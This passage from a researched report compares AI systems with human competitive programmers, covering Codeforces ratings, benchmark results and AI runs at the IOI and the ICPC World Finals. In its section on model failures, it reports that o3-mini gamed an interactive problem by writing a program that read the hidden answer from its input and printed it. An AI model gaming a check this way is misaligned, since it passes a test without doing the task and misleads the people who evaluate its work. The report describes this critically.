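Other companies then began reporting their own ratings, and by 2026 several were above 3000. The table gives the main figures. It includes a rank only where the company stated one or where a Codeforces ranking from about the same time allows a comparison.

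| Model | Tested by | Reported | Estimated rating | Place among humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 2706 | – |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | April 2025 | 2719 | – |
| Seed2.0 Pro | ByteDance | 2026 | 3020 | – |
| GPT-5.2 (high) | ByteDance | 2026 | 3148 | – |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Google | February 2026 | 3455 | 8th or 9th |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 3052 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 3168 | – |
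| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (max) | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 3206 | 23rd |

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the fullest account. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a test on 114 problems from 14 Division 1 contests held from May to November 2025. The model wrote 32 programs for each problem, and DeepSeek randomly selected and ordered ten of them as submissions. It used OpenAI's rule for points, including the human medians. It then averaged the rating over every possible choice and order of the ten, and again over the contests.

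This removes two weaknesses of OpenAI's test. Luck in the order of submissions no longer affects the result, and no scoring function picks the best of a thousand programs. In these respects, DeepSeek's 3206 is the more conservative estimate, and the real improvement over o3 may be larger than the 482-point gap. But DeepSeek had its own experts write the tests instead of using the official ones, and if those tests missed some errors, the rating is too high. DeepSeek also doesn't describe checking, as OpenAI did, that the contests took place after the training data ended.

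The rating depended strongly on how long the model could think. At its second-highest setting, the model was rated 2919, 287 points lower than at its highest. DeepSeek placed the higher rating 23rd on the Codeforces list, which the news site ForkLog reported in its launch coverage as "23rd place among active programmers worldwide".

Google appears to have reported the highest rating of any lab by late 2026. In *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, published in February 2026, Google announced an "Elo of 3455 on Codeforces" for an upgraded version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model reasons at greater length. Google DeepMind explains the test briefly in *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026). The test used 222 problems from Codeforces contests between April and October 2025, and the model had one attempt at each.

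One attempt is stricter than OpenAI's ten, but a single attempt by a system like Deep Think can still use a lot of computation, and Google did not say how much. It also did not explain how it converted solved problems into a rating, how it accounted for time, or whether it compared the model's scores with those of human contestants.

It also left out the easier problems, keeping only those rated above 1500 by clist.by, a website that covers contests on many platforms. Google's test therefore could not detect failures on easy problems, which lose a competitor points and places in a real contest. A dependable competitor rated 3455 almost never fails an easy problem, but o3's record shows that a model can solve very hard problems and still fail one rated 1300.

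The rank implied by Deep Think's 3455 rating depends on the day. One undated Codeforces ranking from 2026 had eight people above that rating, which would put Deep Think 9th, and another from the same year had seven, which would put it 8th. Benq led both rankings with 3792. By the Elo formula, Deep Think would finish ahead of Benq in about 13 percent of contests.

The top human competitors then improved. A Codeforces post of 7 May 2026, *Two Legends.One Milestone.4000 rating* (theoinfo, 2026), congratulated jiangly and tourist, two of the site's best-known competitors, on reaching 4000. The two earlier lists had tourist at 3541 and 3428. Deep Think's chance against a competitor rated 4000 falls to about 4 percent. The rating a model needs for first place on Codeforces can change by several hundred points within months.

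ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reported a rating of 3020 for its Seed2.0 Pro in *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) and measured OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 3148. Interpolating between 175th place at 2727 and DeepSeek's 23rd place at 3206 puts 3020 at about 50th, the rank Altman had claimed for an unreleased model a year earlier.

Ratings in ByteDance's table also vary widely among leading models of the same generation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was rated 1701, about 1,450 points below GPT-5.2. A contest rating is evidently a poor measure of how advanced a model is in general, and a lab that cares about contests can get far higher ratings than one that concentrates on other work.

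### Comparing one lab's figures with another's

Two companies sometimes tested the same model and got different scores. ByteDance measured 2726 for Gemini 3 Pro, while Google's figure for the preview version was 2512, according to the comparison table in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think for complex science and engineering*. That 214-point gap is larger than the gap between Seed2.0 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so rankings that combine scores from different tables are not reliable. Google reported the lower score for its own model, though a lower score for the older model also makes the Deep Think upgrade look larger.

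Comparisons within one table are safer, but they can leave out strong models. Google omitted GPT-5.2, the strongest available rival by ByteDance's measurements, because its requests to OpenAI's servers kept timing out. The best competitor in Google's published comparison was Claude Opus 4.6 at 2352, which made Deep Think's lead look very large.

The number of attempts and the use of tools also vary. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results for OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss models from a single attempt per problem, both with and without a terminal in which the model could run code. ByteDance allowed no tools. The o3 in OpenAI's paper could run code and had ten submissions.

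*Solvita* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for contest problems, is unusually explicit that a simulated rating is not an official one. Human ratings build up over many live rounds, in which a contestant can be tired, unlucky or short of time, whereas the simulated ratings come from a test that the company designed, ran and chose to publish.

Even taken at face value, the announced ratings rose more slowly than the forecast required. The best rose from 2727 in December 2024 to 3455 in February 2026, a gain of 728 points in about 14 months, or about 78 points every 45 days. Meeting Altman's deadline would have taken about 135 points every 45 days from a starting point near 3000. No lab reported a rating that would have put its model first on Codeforces, either by the end of 2025 or in the months that followed.

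## Outside tests on past contest problems

Researchers outside OpenAI could not test its internal models, but they could run the released ones on contest problems. In June 2025, four months after Altman's talk in Tokyo, *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examined reports that language models now outperformed elite human programmers. Its team, which included medallists from international programming contests, concluded that the best humans were still well ahead.

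### How the medallists built the test

The team collected 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC, the IOI and similar contests, up to 25 April 2025. They captured each problem as soon as a contest released it, before anyone could post solutions. The medallists then labelled the problems by hand. Anyone who has solved a problem on Codeforces can edit its topic labels there, and some people mislabel problems as a joke.

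The test has three tiers, based on Codeforces difficulty ratings. Easy problems are rated up to 2000, and a world-class contestant typically solves one in about 15 minutes. Medium problems are rated from 2000 to 3000. Hard problems are rated above 3000, and more than 99.9 percent of contestants fail to solve them.

Each model wrote one C++ program per problem and could not run any code. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its highest setting, did best, with 83.1 percent on the easy tier and 53.5 percent on the medium tier. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro followed with 70.4 and 25.4 percent. All 20 models scored zero on the hard tier. The test did not include the full o3, which OpenAI rated about the same as o4-mini.

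The scores of zero rule out first place, because by the Elo formula a contestant rated 4009, like the Codeforces leader, should solve a problem rated 3300 about 98 percent of the time. But those scores don't show that OpenAI's rating of 2719 for o4-mini was wrong. A person with that rating has a 3 percent chance of solving such a problem, and would fail all of 30 such problems about a third of the time. The easy-tier results are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's figure, because someone rated 2719 should solve at least 98 percent of those problems.

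### Where the models failed

The medallists compared 125 failed programs by o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating. o3-mini made 34 more errors in the logic of the algorithm but 25 fewer in turning an algorithm into code. Only the human programs had mistakes in input and output format. o3-mini also had 45 more programs that failed the examples in the problem statement, which is unsurprising, since it could not run its programs before submitting them.

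The models were strongest on problems that call for standard techniques or careful step-by-step derivation. o4-mini performed above grandmaster level (a Codeforces rating of at least 2400) on problems involving combinatorics, dynamic programming and segment trees (a data structure). Most models fell below 1500 on problems that depend on noticing one simple fact.

One of these is a game rated only 900. Two players take turns removing a number from a list, and neither may take a number smaller than the last one taken. The player who cannot move loses. If every value appears an even number of times, the second player wins by copying each move. Otherwise, the first player wins by taking the largest value that appears an odd number of times, which leaves the opponent in the losing position. Once a solver sees this, the program only has to count how often each value appears, but Gemini 2.5 Pro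 got the problem wrong.

Interactive problems were another weakness. For one from the 2025 ICPC Asia Pacific Championship, o3-mini wrote a program that checked its input for the hidden answer and printed the answer if it was there. Codeforces supplies that answer only in a special mode for testing other people's programs, so in a real contest the program could only have guessed. OpenAI's published o3 rating could not reflect this weakness because the company had left out the one contest with an interactive problem.

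### The gap of 600 points

From these results, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues estimated o4-mini's rating at 2116, 603 points below OpenAI's figure. They used the Elo formula but treated each problem, rather than each human contestant, as an opponent. The estimate is roughly the rating that best fits the model's successes and failures, so it accounts for how hard the problems were. o4-mini solved 75 percent of one group of problems, whose ratings averaged 1777, which gave it an estimated rating of 1923. It solved only 37 percent of the segment-tree problems, but these averaged 2629, and its estimated rating on them was 2495.

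The method does not account for speed. The team argued that some companies add 200 to 300 points to their models' ratings by assuming that a model types infinitely fast. That objection doesn't apply to OpenAI's published method for o3, which used median human times.

Repeated tries explain much of the gap. The rating of o4-mini on its medium setting rose from 1793 with one try to 2334 with ten, but the model still solved no hard problems. The team attributed the remaining gap of about 400 points mainly to tools. A model with a terminal can fix code that does not compile, run the examples, and compare its program's output with that of a slow but reliable one. It can also solve small cases by brute force and look for a pattern, which should help with the kind of problem the models found hardest.

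Nobody tested that explanation directly, and part of the remaining gap may simply reflect a difference in settings. The team tried ten attempts only on the medium setting, because the highest one cost about $200 per pass through the problems. With one attempt, the highest setting scored 323 points above the medium one. If OpenAI's 2719 came from the highest setting, tools may account for much less than 400 points.

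### The case against the forecasts and the reply

*AetherCode* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and the research group M-A-P, supported the sceptical view with a different set of 456 problems, taken from olympiads and university contests held between January 2024 and May 2025. The researchers recruited 67 experienced competitors to write tests to catch wrong programs, and checked the tests against more than 30,000 human solutions. o4-mini again did best, solving 35.5 percent of the problems in one try and 46.6 percent in four. It solved 3.8 percent of the hardest category, which includes problems that no contestant had solved.

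The case against OpenAI's forecast was that hard problems decide contests at the highest level, and released models could solve almost none of them. Those models were also unreliable on problems that top competitors find routine. About halfway through 2025, AI seemed far from first place.

However, both tests restricted the models more than contests restrict people, who can compile their programs, try the examples and resubmit after a failure. *AetherCode* also limited each answer, including the model's reasoning, to 32,768 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). That limit probably cut off many attempts at hard problems, because in the medallists' test o4-mini used an average of 23,819 tokens per problem, and some attempts reached 100,000.

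Altman was also talking about a model that OpenAI had not released. Within months the company had better results from unreleased systems. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* reported that one of them scored below only five of the 330 contestants at the 2025 IOI, and Willison (2025) relayed OpenAI's account of using GPT-5 with an experimental model on that year's ICPC problems. Tests of released models showed what the public could use, which was some months behind OpenAI's internal systems.

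Even the released models looked better in some other tests. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025), also published in June, scored them on past IOIs and ICPC World Finals. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned the equivalent of one silver and five bronze medals at the IOI, and a result on an ICPC final reached gold level. A model can earn a medal at a school olympiad and still fail every problem rated above 3000, so the two June papers differ more in what they count as elite than in what they found about the models.

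### Scores since then

Scores on the hard tier soon rose above zero. *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, an Nvidia report by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), lists newer models' scores on two later sets of LiveCodeBench Pro problems, from January to April and from April to July 2025. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one try, with the earlier set first.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
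| o4-mini (high) | 85.4 / 84.5 | 51.7 / 29.8 | 0 / 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.7 / 88.5 | 48.1 / 43.1 | 0 / 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.4 / 94.8 | 70.0 / 45.6 | 5.9 / 7.7 |
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 96.6 / 91.8 | 75.0 / 59.6 | 5.9 / 23.1 |

The percentages are consistent with tiers of 17 and 13 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 solved about four of 30 and Gemini 3 Pro about two. OpenAI and Google had released both models by Altman's deadline, the end of 2025, so this is the best outside measure of released models at that point. If the hard problems had an average rating of about 3300, a person rated a little under 3000 would be expected to solve about four of 30. Someone with that rating is an excellent competitor but about 1,000 points below the leader.

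By September 2026, GLM 5.2, a freely downloadable model from China, was doing better overall than GPT-5.2. Ficek and colleagues found that it solved 83.8 percent of LiveCodeBench Pro problems in one try, ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 78.2 percent. GPT-5.2's scores average about 77 percent when weighted by the size of each tier.

These overall scores are a poor guide to performance on hard problems. Only about 9 percent of the problems in the two 2025 sets are hard, so a model could fail all of them and still score about 91 percent. Scores from the two Nvidia papers are also only roughly comparable. Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored 45.6 percent in the September paper, but its combined results in the earlier paper come to about 61 percent.

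The same model can look much weaker on a full contest. With a single program per problem, GLM 5.2 averaged 396 points (66 percent) on the 2025 IOI, below the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. It solved 65.7 percent of the 2025 ICPC problems, or about eight of 12.

The best closed models had done better by the autumn. On 29 October 2026, *IOI* (2026), a ranking by the model-testing company Vals AI, listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 100 percent on 18 problems from three years of the olympiad. GPT-6.1 Sol came third with 96.89 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February, scored 51.83 percent.

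Vals AI let the models write and run code but gave them no internet access. It graded only the final program for each problem, using the official tests. This is stricter than the olympiad in one respect, because contestants there may submit 50 times per task and see their scores, while the models had no scores to guide them. The models also had far more computation than in the medallists' test. GPT-6 Astra used an average of about 960,000 tokens per attempt and cost $6.50, compared with 10 cents for o4-mini in June 2025.

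### What published problems leave out

Most of these tests ignore time, which is one reason a perfect score on past problems doesn't amount to winning a contest. Time matters less at the IOI, where speed earns no points. Gemini 4 Argon averaged 24 minutes per attempt, so it could work through six problems one after another in about two and a half of the ten hours contestants have. On Codeforces, though, the points for a problem fall every minute, so a model that solves every problem can still lose to a person who solves them faster.

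Models may also have seen published problems, or discussions of them, in training. *AetherCode* shows some signs of this. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 33.7 percent of the 2024 problems but 25 percent of those from 2025, and ByteDance's own Seed-1.6 dropped from 28.3 to 14.7 percent. But only 56 problems were from 2025, and they may have been harder. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues saw o4-mini's rating fall from above 2300 to about 1900 over successive contests. They suggested another cause, that problem setters had begun choosing tasks that AI does badly, to make cheating harder.

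Leaked solutions cannot explain all of the later progress. Ficek and colleagues removed every LiveCodeBench Pro problem from the data they used to further train a small model, and its score still rose from 17.6 to 71.6 percent. Vals AI included the 2026 olympiad because its problems were published after the leading models were trained. Many models scored lowest on that year's problems, but Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra got full marks on them too.

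*BenchEvolver* (2026) tested models on new problems made by altering old ones from LiveCodeBench. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) now lists that older, easier collection as archived, with a top score of 90.52 percent. On a set of 91 problems, most of them altered, GPT-5.5 scored 62.6 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 27.5 percent. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only problems that the tested models, taken together, solved at most 75 percent of the time. The results show that hard variants are still easy to find, but not that models had memorised the originals.

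Comparing a model with the best humans is even harder. If a model solves every problem, the Elo method can't set an upper limit on its rating, because a higher rating always fits the results better. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report from the Chinese company StepFun, raises a similar concern about Codeforces' Division 2 rounds, where the top models do so well that their estimated ratings may be outliers.

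Comparing models with real contestants avoids that problem. *LiveOIBench*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compared 34 models with the people who had entered the same olympiads. The best model, GPT-5, beat most of them but not the top medallists. By the 2026 IOI, AI systems had outscored even the best contestant, at least on paper. That contestant scored 498.27 out of 600, while the two leading models got full marks on the same problems and an Nvidia system that attempted them during the contest scored 535.4. But IOI contestants are school students, and the adults at the top of the Codeforces and AtCoder rankings have no scores on these tests.

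## Results at the International Olympiad in Informatics, 2024 to 2026

AI systems attempted the IOI while the contest was under way in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The 2024 system beat about half of the contestants, the 2025 system beat all but five, and the 2026 system beat everyone. Because the problems were new to the systems, these runs are better evidence than tests on published problems. Each system also worked within the contest's limits of ten hours in total and 50 submissions per problem.

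### 2024: choosing 50 programs from many thousands

OpenAI's system for the 2024 olympiad was o1-ioi. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* describes how the researchers split each problem into its subtasks and had the model write 10,000 programs for each subtask. The system then selected 50 programs to submit.

OpenAI first grouped programs that behaved alike. The model wrote generators that produced random test inputs, and validators that checked whether an input obeyed the subtask's limits. OpenAI kept 256 inputs that at least three quarters of the validators accepted, ran every candidate program on them, and grouped programs whose outputs all matched. Nobody knew the right outputs, but if a problem has only one right answer, all correct programs must agree. For the Backspace problem, a program that only checks whether the letters occur in the right order would wrongly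 print YES on some inputs, which would separate it from the correct programs.

The system then ranked the groups. A learned scoring function estimated the quality of each program, and programs lost marks for errors on the generated inputs or for failing the published examples. A group's score was its programs' average score, minus a penalty for each submission already made from the group, so the system moved on to another group after a few failures. OpenAI set the size of the penalties by simulating the process on problems from earlier olympiads.

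The system took the subtasks in turn, starting with the hardest, and stopped working on a subtask once it had full marks. A solved subtask also helped with any harder one that included it. Suppose Backspace had a subtask for strings of up to 15 letters and the system had solved it. A program for longer strings that gave different answers from that solution on short ones was almost certainly wrong, and the system could discard it without using a submission.

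o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. About half of the contestants win a medal, so it narrowly missed bronze. Fifty programs picked at random would have scored 156 on average, so all this machinery was worth 57 points. When OpenAI dropped the selection method and allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold threshold of about 360. The model had written programs worth another 149 points but could not tell which ones they were.

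OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, which scored 395.64 with a much simpler method. o3 wrote 1,024 programs per problem from the full statement, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. The test was retrospective, but the contest took place after the model's training data ended, and OpenAI found no sign of leaked problems. When Altman made his forecast in February 2025, OpenAI's best result during an actual olympiad was still in the middle of the field.

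### 2025: sixth place in an online track

The 2025 olympiad, held in Sucre, Bolivia, from 27 July to 3 August, was the last before the forecast's deadline. The IOI lists 330 contestants from 84 countries and a gold threshold of 438.30 points. OpenAI's system scored 533.29, behind five students. The winner, Hengxi Liu, scored 591.23.

OpenAI did not train a special model this time. According to The Decoder, it combined several general-purpose reasoning models, the best of which had just reached gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad. Another model and a basic heuristic chose which programs to submit. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown suggested that by the following year a model might do better on its own than with any selection method the team could devise.

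*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) lists the scores for each problem. It also reports a test the researchers ran after the contest, using gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's freely downloadable model, with a selection method called GenCluster.

| Problem | Hengxi Liu | OpenAI's system | gpt-oss-120b with GenCluster |
|---|---|---|---|
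| Souvenirs | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Triple Peaks | 100 | 75.29 | 87.66 |
| World Map | 100 | 93 | 72 |
| Festival | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| Migrations | 91.23 | 65 | 22.09 |
| Obstacles for a Llama | 100 | 100 | 83 |
| Total | 591.23 | 533.29 | 446.75 |

OpenAI's system earned full marks on three problems. It finished 58 points behind Liu, and 51 of those points came from Migrations and Triple Peaks. On Triple Peaks it also scored lower than gpt-oss-120b, a much weaker model. OpenAI has not disclosed how much computation the system used.

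OpenAI's run was part of an AI contest that the IOI organised, but nobody supervised the run. According to the minutes of the IOI's International Committee (IOI, 2025), companies could compete on site, where staff checked that the system had no internet access and no meaningful human help, or online, under an "honour system". OpenAI competed online and had to state, when it published its result, that nobody had verified the absence of human involvement. The IOI's *Minutes of the Meetings 27 July 2025* (2025), which cover the assembly of national delegations, mention one company on site and four online, though the committee had earlier heard of only two online. The minutes don't name the entrants.

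Many delegates were angry that they had not heard about the contest sooner, and some asked how much the companies were paying. The IOI would not give figures, but its treasurer called the sums substantial, and OpenAI was one of the olympiad's new sponsors. The sponsorship gives little reason to doubt the score, because judging software marks the programs automatically. The lack of supervision is a more serious weakness, since some OpenAI employees could have helped the system with a hard problem, although there is no evidence that anyone did.

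These doubts make little difference to the forecast, because secret help or extra computing power could only have raised the score, and the system still came sixth. OpenAI had almost five months left before the end of 2025, but no other olympiad would take place in that time.

### 2026: Nvidia's system outscores every student

The next olympiad took place in Tashkent, Uzbekistan, in August 2026, with 386 contestants according to Euronews' *From code to reasoning* (2026). During the two contest days, a team at Nvidia ran a system on the same problems before they became public. The system scored 535.4 points, while the best student scored 498.27 and the gold threshold was 361.12.

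Ficek and colleagues, who built the system, started from one of Nvidia's own large models, Nemotron-3-Ultra. They trained it further on solutions and reasoning written by GLM 5.2, the Chinese model that had done well in their tests on older problems. The selection method, GenCorrect, spends the 50 submissions for each problem in five rounds of ten:

1. **Generating.** The model writes up to 200 programs. It sees all the subtasks at once and chooses one to aim at.
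2. **Selecting.** The system discards programs that do not compile and picks ten that differ as much as possible. It starts with one that looks complete and well formed, then repeatedly adds the program least similar to those it already has. Each remaining program joins the most similar of the ten, and the best-looking program in each group goes forward. Ten near-copies would probably all fail for the same reason.
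3. **Submitting.** The judge returns a score for each subtask.
4. **Refining.** The model receives the problem again with the best scores so far and a few earlier programs, chosen because they did well overall or made progress on unsolved subtasks. It may borrow from them or start afresh.

The system keeps track of its progress in the same way as the IOI's scoring. If A_r(t) is the best score on subtask t after round r, then

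A_r(t) = max(A_{r−1}(t), best score on subtask t in round r)

If the first round solves every subtask but the last, the model knows that it should work on that one.

o1-ioi also learned from the judge, but only to choose better among programs it had already written. GenCorrect writes new programs after it has seen the scores, much as a contestant would. On the 2025 problems, an earlier version of the system averaged 343.9 points after one round and 502.0 after five. Some of that gain would have come simply from having 50 submissions instead of ten.

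For the live run, the team changed the last round because the system's progress had tended to slow by then. The model wrote 1,000 programs instead of 200, and also wrote generators and validators to produce 100 test inputs, much as o1-ioi had done. The system ran all the programs on these inputs, ranked them with a scoring script the model had written for the problem, and submitted the top ten. To produce so many programs in time, the team stored the model's numbers at lower precision. This made the model 3.7 times as fast but cut its average score with a single program per problem from 59.4 to 52.8 percent on the 2025 problems.

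Nvidia's run was less official than OpenAI's in 2025. Ficek and colleagues describe it as unofficial and unsupervised, although the system used the contest's submission platform and had no internet access. They also thank the IOI for its support, so the organisers presumably knew about the run. Supervision matters more here than it did in 2025 because the result was first place. But the team ran the standard version of GenCorrect five more times after the contest, and the scores averaged 521.72. The live result therefore looks normal for the system and can be explained without undisclosed help.

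The scores in those five runs ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The lowest was about three points below the best student's score, so the system could have lost to that student.

Lower human scores also contributed a lot to its lead. The earlier version's average of 502.0 on the 2025 problems was 89 points below that year's winner. From 2025 to 2026, the average for the standard method rose by only about 20 points, while the best human score fell by 93 and the gold threshold by 77. The contestants were different, and the problems were probably harder. One medallist wrote in the Swiss team's diary, *IOI 2026* (Zhong, 2026), that the second day had felt "way too hard". Four of the six problems were interactive, a type AI models had struggled with in the June 2025 tests. Nvidia's system evidently did well on most of them, since it lost fewer than 65 points in the whole contest.

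It is unclear whether the IOI held an AI contest of its own in 2026. In an informal vote in 2025, delegates supported future AI contests by 32 to 1 and strongly preferred to allow only on-site entries. The scientific committee also wanted companies to bring their hardware to the contest so that the IOI could enforce limits on it. According to the IOI's *Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings* (2026), the president intended to hold a contest that August, but the committee had not yet agreed. It set up a working group, which needed a clear plan by June. The IOI does not seem to have published anything since that settles the matter, and neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have announced an entry.

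### The computing power behind the scores

Nvidia used up to 760 of its GB300 processors at once, while each student had one computer. The system could write up to 1,800 programs for each problem, or 10,800 in all. If these were as long as the model's answers to the 2025 problems, they came to about 900 million tokens of reasoning and code. Ficek and colleagues accept that the result is not "an equal-resource comparison with human contestants" and describe it as a comparison of whole systems under the same limits on time and submissions.

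The IOI's format suits a system with a lot of computing power. The system can use the full five hours each day without losing points, and the judge's scores for each subtask help it decide what to try next. Samadi and colleagues measured the effect of generating more programs with gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 problems. The model scored 332.27 points with 50 programs per subtask, enough for a bronze medal, and 446.75 with 5,000, enough for gold. Both runs were limited to 50 submissions per problem. The larger run used about 7.3 billion tokens to write the programs and about the same number to compare them.

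Generating more programs helps only if the system can pick out the good ones. When Samadi and colleagues picked submissions at random from the large pool, the score was 300.10. Favouring the largest groups of programs with matching outputs did no better, at 299.87, probably because many programs share the same mistake on hard problems. GenCluster had the model compare programs from different groups in pairs, ten times per group, and ranked the groups by their number of wins. This raised the score by nearly 147 points.

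Computing power can't explain all of the improvement since 2024, because a better model can make up for writing fewer programs. On the 2024 problems, o3 wrote about 1,000 programs per problem and scored far more than o1-ioi had with 10,000 per subtask. On the 2025 problems, Nvidia's smallest contest model, which uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, averaged 468.2 points with GenCorrect, also above the gold threshold.

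The objection is strongest against the claim that the model itself is a better programmer than the students. With one program per problem, the model used in the live run would have scored about 317 points in 2025, in the bronze range. That comparison is unfair to the model, since students can test their programs and resubmit. But the gap between 317 and the scores Nvidia reached with GenCorrect shows how much of the performance came from the harness and the processors. The forecasts were about rank, and contest rankings don't depend on cost, so a win by an expensive system would still count towards them.

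### A contest for school students

The IOI's contestants are still at school, but they are a very strong field because each country sends only a few. With its full selection method, o1-ioi had an estimated Codeforces rating above 98 percent of the site's competitors, yet it beat only about half of the students at the IOI. Some IOI winners go on to become the best competitive programmers in the world. The Codeforces competitor tourist, who spoke at the opening ceremony in Tashkent, finished first at three IOIs.

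The IOI excludes adults who have trained for many more years, including tourist. Losing to students is therefore much stronger evidence that a system is not the world's best than beating them is evidence that it is. OpenAI's sixth place in 2025 is strong evidence that its system was not yet number one that summer, though a single contest always involves some luck.

Nvidia's first place in 2026 supports the narrower conclusion that an AI system with large amounts of computing power could outscore the best school students on new algorithm problems. The top student finished almost 102 points short of full marks, so a stronger human could have beaten the system's 535.4.

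## Results at the 2025 ICPC World Finals

A month after OpenAI's sixth place at the IOI, OpenAI and Google ran AI systems on the problems from the ICPC World Finals, the contest for university teams. The contest took place in Baku, Azerbaijan, on 4 September 2025. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, the best human team solved 11, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10.

### The human contest

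The ICPC (2025) scoreboard lists 139 teams, which solved an average of 6.4 problems each. All but one team solved Problem L, while only eight solved B and two solved G. Nobody solved Problem C, and only four teams submitted a program for it, once each.

St. Petersburg State University won narrowly. It solved its 11th problem, G, on the third try, two minutes before the end of the five hours. Without G, it would have had ten problems in 1,140 minutes and finished behind the University of Tokyo, which solved ten in 1,116. (These totals include penalties for rejected attempts.)

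The table sets the two AI systems beside the leading teams, although neither system had an official rank.

| | Problems solved | Total time (minutes) | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's system | 12 | – | 20 |
| St. Petersburg State University | 11 | 1,478 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 | 677 | 17 |
| University of Tokyo | 10 | 1,116 | 11 |

### OpenAI's two models

OpenAI used general-purpose reasoning models, none of them trained specifically for the ICPC. GPT-5, which was already publicly available, and an unreleased experimental model both wrote candidate programs, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad reported that GPT-5 had answered 11 problems correctly, each on the system's first submission. The experimental model solved the last and hardest problem on the ninth submission.

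Ahmed El-Kishky, who led the research, gave a slightly different account on the podcast covered in *How OpenAI Trained for Its Big Coding Victory* (Crouse, 2025). He said that GPT-5 was faster, but that the experimental model was more powerful and solved the last problem on its second attempt. Both accounts can be true if GPT-5 wrote the first seven programs submitted for that problem and the experimental model wrote the other two.

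Rohaninejad's statement did not name the hardest problem, which took nine submissions. One Codeforces commenter understood OpenAI to be claiming that GPT-5 had solved Problem C. If GPT-5 did solve C, then St. Petersburg also solved the hardest problem, because C was the only one that team missed.

Rohaninejad also stressed that the system had no "bespoke test-time harness". In Baku, OpenAI let a model choose which solutions to submit instead of using the elaborate selection procedure it had designed for the 2024 olympiad. The system still had a harness in the broad sense, since it had two models make several attempts each and filtered the results.

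### Gemini and Problem C

Google's system consisted of several Gemini agents. According to *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025), each agent proposed its own solution, ran code and tests in a terminal, and then revised its work based on all the attempts so far.

Gemini solved eight problems within 45 minutes. At the same point in the human contest, no team had solved more than four, and all 139 teams together had solved five different problems. Gemini solved two more within three hours and finished with ten. Its result would have placed it second among the university teams, or third if OpenAI's system had been in the same table. Human teams solved both problems it missed.

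One of the first eight problems it solved was Problem C, in which a network of ducts carries liquid to a set of reservoirs. The program must set the ducts so that all the reservoirs fill as quickly as possible. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, so no program can try all of the infinitely many settings.

Gemini's solution gives each reservoir a priority, a number that sets how much the liquid reaching it counts. With the priorities fixed, the program only has to find the setting with the highest weighted total flow. It can do this with dynamic programming, a standard technique that solves small parts of a problem first and combines their solutions into the full answer.

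The remaining task is to choose the priorities. Let f_i(x) be the rate at which reservoir i fills under setting x, and let the priorities w_i be non-negative numbers that add up to 1. If the reservoirs are the same size, the slowest one determines when all of them are full, so the program wants the setting that makes the smallest f_i(x) as large as possible. The minimax theorem, a result best known from game theory, gives

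max over x of min over i of f_i(x) = min over w of max over x of Σ w_i f_i(x)

The left side is the original problem. On the right, the program finds the best flow for each choice of priorities, then searches for the priorities that minimize that flow.

A simple case with two reservoirs shows why this works. Suppose sending all the liquid to reservoir A fills it at 6 litres a minute, and sending it all to B fills B at 3. The best split sends a third of the liquid to A and two thirds to B, so that each fills at 2 litres a minute. If A has priority w and B has priority 1 − w, sending everything to A has a value of 6w, and sending everything to B has a value of 3(1 − w). The larger of these two values is smallest when they are equal, at w = 1/3, where both are 2. This matches the rate from the best split, and the program found it without having to consider a partly open duct.

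The best flow, plotted against the priorities, forms a bowl-shaped curve or surface with a single lowest level. Gemini's program finds the bottom by ternary search. It tries two values of a priority, discards the part of the range beyond the worse one, and repeats. When there are several priorities, it runs one search inside another.

It is hard to say how far beyond the students this problem was, because teams had little time for a problem that looked very difficult, and 135 never submitted anything for it. But Gemini solved it within half an hour, which is strong evidence that the system could quickly find an unfamiliar combination of ideas.

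### The conditions for the AI systems

OpenAI competed on site and, in the statement quoted by VentureBeat, described its run as an official entry in the ICPC's "onsite AI track". Its system received the same PDF of problems as the teams and had the same five hours. The contest's judging system marked OpenAI's programs at the same time as the students'. The models could compile and test code in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running programs, but had no internet access, as El-Kishky later confirmed to Willison.

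The ICPC said the run took place "under ICPC oversight". It also said that it had added a special AI test environment to the judging system and that OpenAI's team "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment". Competitors quoted these passages under a Codeforces post by jonathanirvings, and one found the wording suspicious. It is unclear what the oversight involved or which restrictions the ICPC lifted, other than the rule that each student team shares one computer.

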